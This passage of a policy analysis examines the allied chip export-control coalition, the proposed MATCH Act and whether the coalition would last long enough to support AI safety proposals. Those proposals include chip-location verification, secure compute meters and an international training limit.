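By 4 December no ally had announced new controls to satisfy the bill. This is only weak evidence that the threat has failed, because an ally that complies before the vote loses any chance of stopping the bill. Even a government that expects to comply therefore has reason to resist until then, but its incentives change once the president signs. The Dutch kept control of licensing decisions in September 2024 by adopting their own rule, and they would probably do so again for sales of new machines. Servicing is harder to predict, since the final text may leave room to bargain.

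Yet American officials made the 2024 threat in private, so the Dutch government could present its new licence requirement as its own decision. That would be hard to do under a deadline written into American law. Jetten and Sjoerdsma have now told voters, other European governments and Congress that the bill violates Dutch sovereignty, so matching it would do them far more political damage at home than it would have in April. Kurizaki's argument for private threats predicts this, but Washington is also asking for much more than in 2024, which alone could explain the louder resistance.

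A threat can also secure only the cooperation it spells out. The 2023 understanding was vague, but the allies later added machines to it, and officials could settle new problems by talking to each other. The MATCH Act requires controls with the "same practical effect" as the American ones, and American officials alone would judge whether an ally's rules meet that test. An ally in that position has reason to do only what the law requires, yet Washington will need Dutch or Japanese officials to tell it if Chinese factories find a machine or part that the February 2027 list omits.

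The senators' own preference for incentives suggests a better bargain. Washington could offer a binding promise to lift its controls when an ally matches them, a say over American chip sales to China, or lower tariffs for countries that restrict their toolmakers. To make the first offer, Congress would only have to change "may" to "shall".

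## What coalition durability means for governing AI through chips

How long the allies keep their controls also matters for AI safety, because several safety proposals rely on the same few suppliers. Some of these proposals would take longer to set up than the chip controls have lasted so far.

### Why chips

A government that wants to limit dangerous AI can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy over the internet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips, officials can count them and calculate their computing power, and only a few companies can make them.

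*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) includes chips among the goods that are strategic because they have few suppliers and few substitutes. Another of its examples is nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. In the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany from importing nitrate from Chile, but Germany learned to make it from nitrogen in the air and fought on until 1918.

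AI chips have very few suppliers. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies processor wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as three bottlenecks in production. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, notes that nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, which lets Epoch AI use customs records to estimate where they end up. This concentration also means that a war over Taiwan could cut off the coalition's own supply.

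Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for large clusters of chips operating in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of total performance and China 15 percent. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen.

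### Three uses for a lasting coalition

One use of chip controls is to keep a lead over China in AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms, and that their main advantage is computing power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. American chip designers, TSMC and the memory makers can withhold finished chips, but keeping China from making more of its own also requires the toolmakers' cooperation. If some chips or tools still reach China, the lead shrinks but does not disappear.

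Suppliers could also attach safety conditions to their sales. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training. They would give each chip a digital identity, record every change of owner and later require hardware safeguards. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips.

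Location would be a natural condition to start with. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses ways of verifying where a chip is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after $t$ seconds limits the chip's distance to

$$d \leq \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and so cannot be in mainland China.

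Conditions on chip sales work only while buyers who reject them can't get chips elsewhere. Huawei makes too few AI chips to supply many such buyers today, but to keep its output low, the toolmakers would have to withhold machines from China for as long as the conditions were meant to apply. The conditions would also fall mostly on American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Washington could regulate them directly without involving any ally.

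The most demanding use of chip governance is verifying an international limit on AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). Member countries would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Under one scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), exports of AI chips to listed countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority.

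An Nvidia H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A thousand of them would reach the limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

Stanford HAI puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so someone could break the limit in a month with about 1,000 H100s, or one in every 17,000. A run barely above the limit would do little harm, since companies have already trained much larger models. But the limit would have to fall as programmers learned to do more with less computing power. For example, Stanford HAI says OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

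Verification would also need hardware that does not exist yet. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist a government that wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all.

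| Use | Who has to cooperate | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over China | Chip designers, TSMC and memory makers for chips; American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers for machines | As long as the lead matters |
| Safety conditions | The same suppliers | As long as the conditions apply |
| Verified training limit | The same suppliers, plus China and its own chipmakers | 5.5 to 8 years of preparation, then the life of the agreement |

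### How long would three suppliers stay?

Suppose an embargo on some machine needs the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and each has the same chance $h$ of leaving in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all three are still in after $T$ years is

$$P = (1-h)^{3T}$$

If $h$ is 5 percent, the coalition lasts ten years with probability $0.95^{30}$, about 21 percent. If $h$ is 2 percent, the probability is about 55 percent. The table also includes a good with a single supplier, such as an EUV machine.

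| Years | One supplier, 5% a year | Three suppliers, 5% a year | Three suppliers, 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 74% | 89% |
| 5.5 | 75% | 43% | 72% |
| 8 | 66% | 29% | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% | 55% |

At 5 percent, the coalition would probably last long enough to delay China by a year or two, but would more likely than not break up before secure meters were widespread.

Nobody knows the true yearly risk that a government will withdraw. By December 2026 the three governments had kept their tool controls for a combined total of about 11 years without a public withdrawal. The chance of this is 57 percent if each government's yearly risk is 5 percent, and 31 percent if it is 10 percent, so the record rules out neither figure. CoCom lasted 44 years. Three independent suppliers, each with a 5 percent yearly risk, would have about a one in a thousand chance of all staying that long, so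 CoCom's members evidently had a lower risk or did not decide independently. But they also granted one another many exceptions, and a coalition can keep all its members while withholding less and less from its target.

The assumption of independence is wrong in two ways, which push the estimate in opposite directions. A shared fear of China holds all three governments in at once. Suppose there is an even chance that China will look threatening for the whole decade, in which case each government's yearly risk is 1 percent, and an even chance that it will not, in which case the risk is 9 percent. The average risk at the start is still 5 percent, but the chance of lasting ten years is now

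$$\frac{0.99^{30} + 0.91^{30}}{2} \approx 40\%$$

Treating the three suppliers' decisions as independent therefore makes the coalition look too fragile. If the three always stayed or left together, the chance of the coalition holding would be 60 percent, the same as for a single supplier. But a shared cause can also end all three countries' controls at once. If Washington traded away its own tool controls for Chinese minerals, neither ally would have much reason to keep restricting its firms.

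One exit also makes others more likely, because companies in the country that leaves take sales from companies in the countries that stay. This does not by itself change the 21 percent chance that the embargo survives, since an embargo that needs all three members has already failed at the first exit. But a government that expects another to leave may leave first to keep its companies from losing customers, and then 21 percent is too high. The effect is larger for a coalition that needs only two of its three members. With an independent 5 percent yearly risk of exit for each member, the probability that at least two remain after ten years is 65 percent. If the first exit raises the yearly risk for each of the others to 20 percent, that probability falls to 34 percent.

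The allies maintain their controls for the same reasons, American pressure and concern about China, so the shared-threat error is probably the larger one for now. A summit deal would therefore endanger the coalition more than the Netherlands or Japan leaving on its own.

### What the bought time is worth

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much controls could widen the American lead. In one scenario, Washington bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces strict limits on remote use and smuggling and stops licensing H200 sales. The Commerce Department took a step towards the second scenario in November 2026, when it issued a rule closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in foreign data centres. The table shows American computing power as a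 multiple of what Chinese companies can use.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group says that strict enforcement would double the 2027 multiple from 6 to 12. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that is behind by a factor of $R$ has what the leader had

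$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln 3.3}\ \text{years}$$

earlier. A factor of 6 is a lead of 1.5 years and a factor of 12 is 2.1 years, so strict enforcement would add about seven months. The lead in AI models could be shorter, because Chinese labs can learn from published research and from American models' answers.

By 2030, Chinese chip production would matter as much as American enforcement. If production grew fast, the American lead under strict enforcement would be 5x instead of 17x, the same as under bargaining with slow production growth. That growth depends partly on foreign chipmaking machines, so Washington cannot secure the larger lead without Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

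The value of an extra seven months or two years depends on what people would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says there was good reason not to slow down in 2023, because AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about how they might go wrong. He thinks current models can teach them a great deal, and that even an extra year or two of work on alignment, or making AI act as its developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and export controls are a way to slow China. Amodei also has a commercial interest in denying chips to Chinese AI companies, because Anthropic competes with them.

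Nothing in the chip controls requires American companies to use the time they gain for safety, and they can use it to go faster instead. The commitments so far are small. In November Amodei proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks if it continued throughout. He thinks a very low level of risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide. If he is right, the time gained is mainly useful for reaching an agreement with China.

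Governments could use the time to build the means of verification. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use their AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. If work on secure meters began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, based on Ansari's figures. China would spend the same years building its own chipmaking machines, and each machine would make it harder to track chips through today's suppliers.

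### Does denial prevent an agreement?

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, but also to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines. Beijing rejected the plan as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of governing AI through computing power, and criticises the belief that whoever builds the most capable AI first will win everything. A Chinese official who thinks Washington holds that belief has reason to see a proposed training limit as another way to keep China behind.

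Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would try to slow China down only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. A pause risks giving Beijing much of what it wants before Beijing has promised anything.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) instead recommends negotiating while keeping the controls. The case for this is that Beijing will accept inspectors only in return for something it wants, such as access to chips. Some evidence suggests that a country can cooperate with a rival while denying it technology. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit missiles in 1972 and 1987, while CoCom was withholding technology from the Soviet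 Union.

The Cold War comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal when it signed arms control agreements. CoCom did not stop it from building the weapons under negotiation, whereas the chip controls withhold from China the chips that would be counted under an AI agreement. Setting up a hotline also requires far less trust than letting inspectors into a data centre.

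The United States and China might still find a trade. Selling China ordinary chips would give up the effort to deny it computing power, but if the chips had secure meters, other countries could check how China used them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an agreement is hard to protect against a country that later decides to break it. Washington would therefore want to keep withholding chipmaking machines even after it sold the chips, so that China could not quickly replace the metered chips with its own. Beijing would see that as permanent dependence, and might refuse for that reason alone.

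Such an offer is worth most to Beijing if it expects the allies to keep refusing to sell. If Chinese officials think ASML and Tokyo Electron will be selling freely again in five years, they can wait for the machines instead of signing an agreement.
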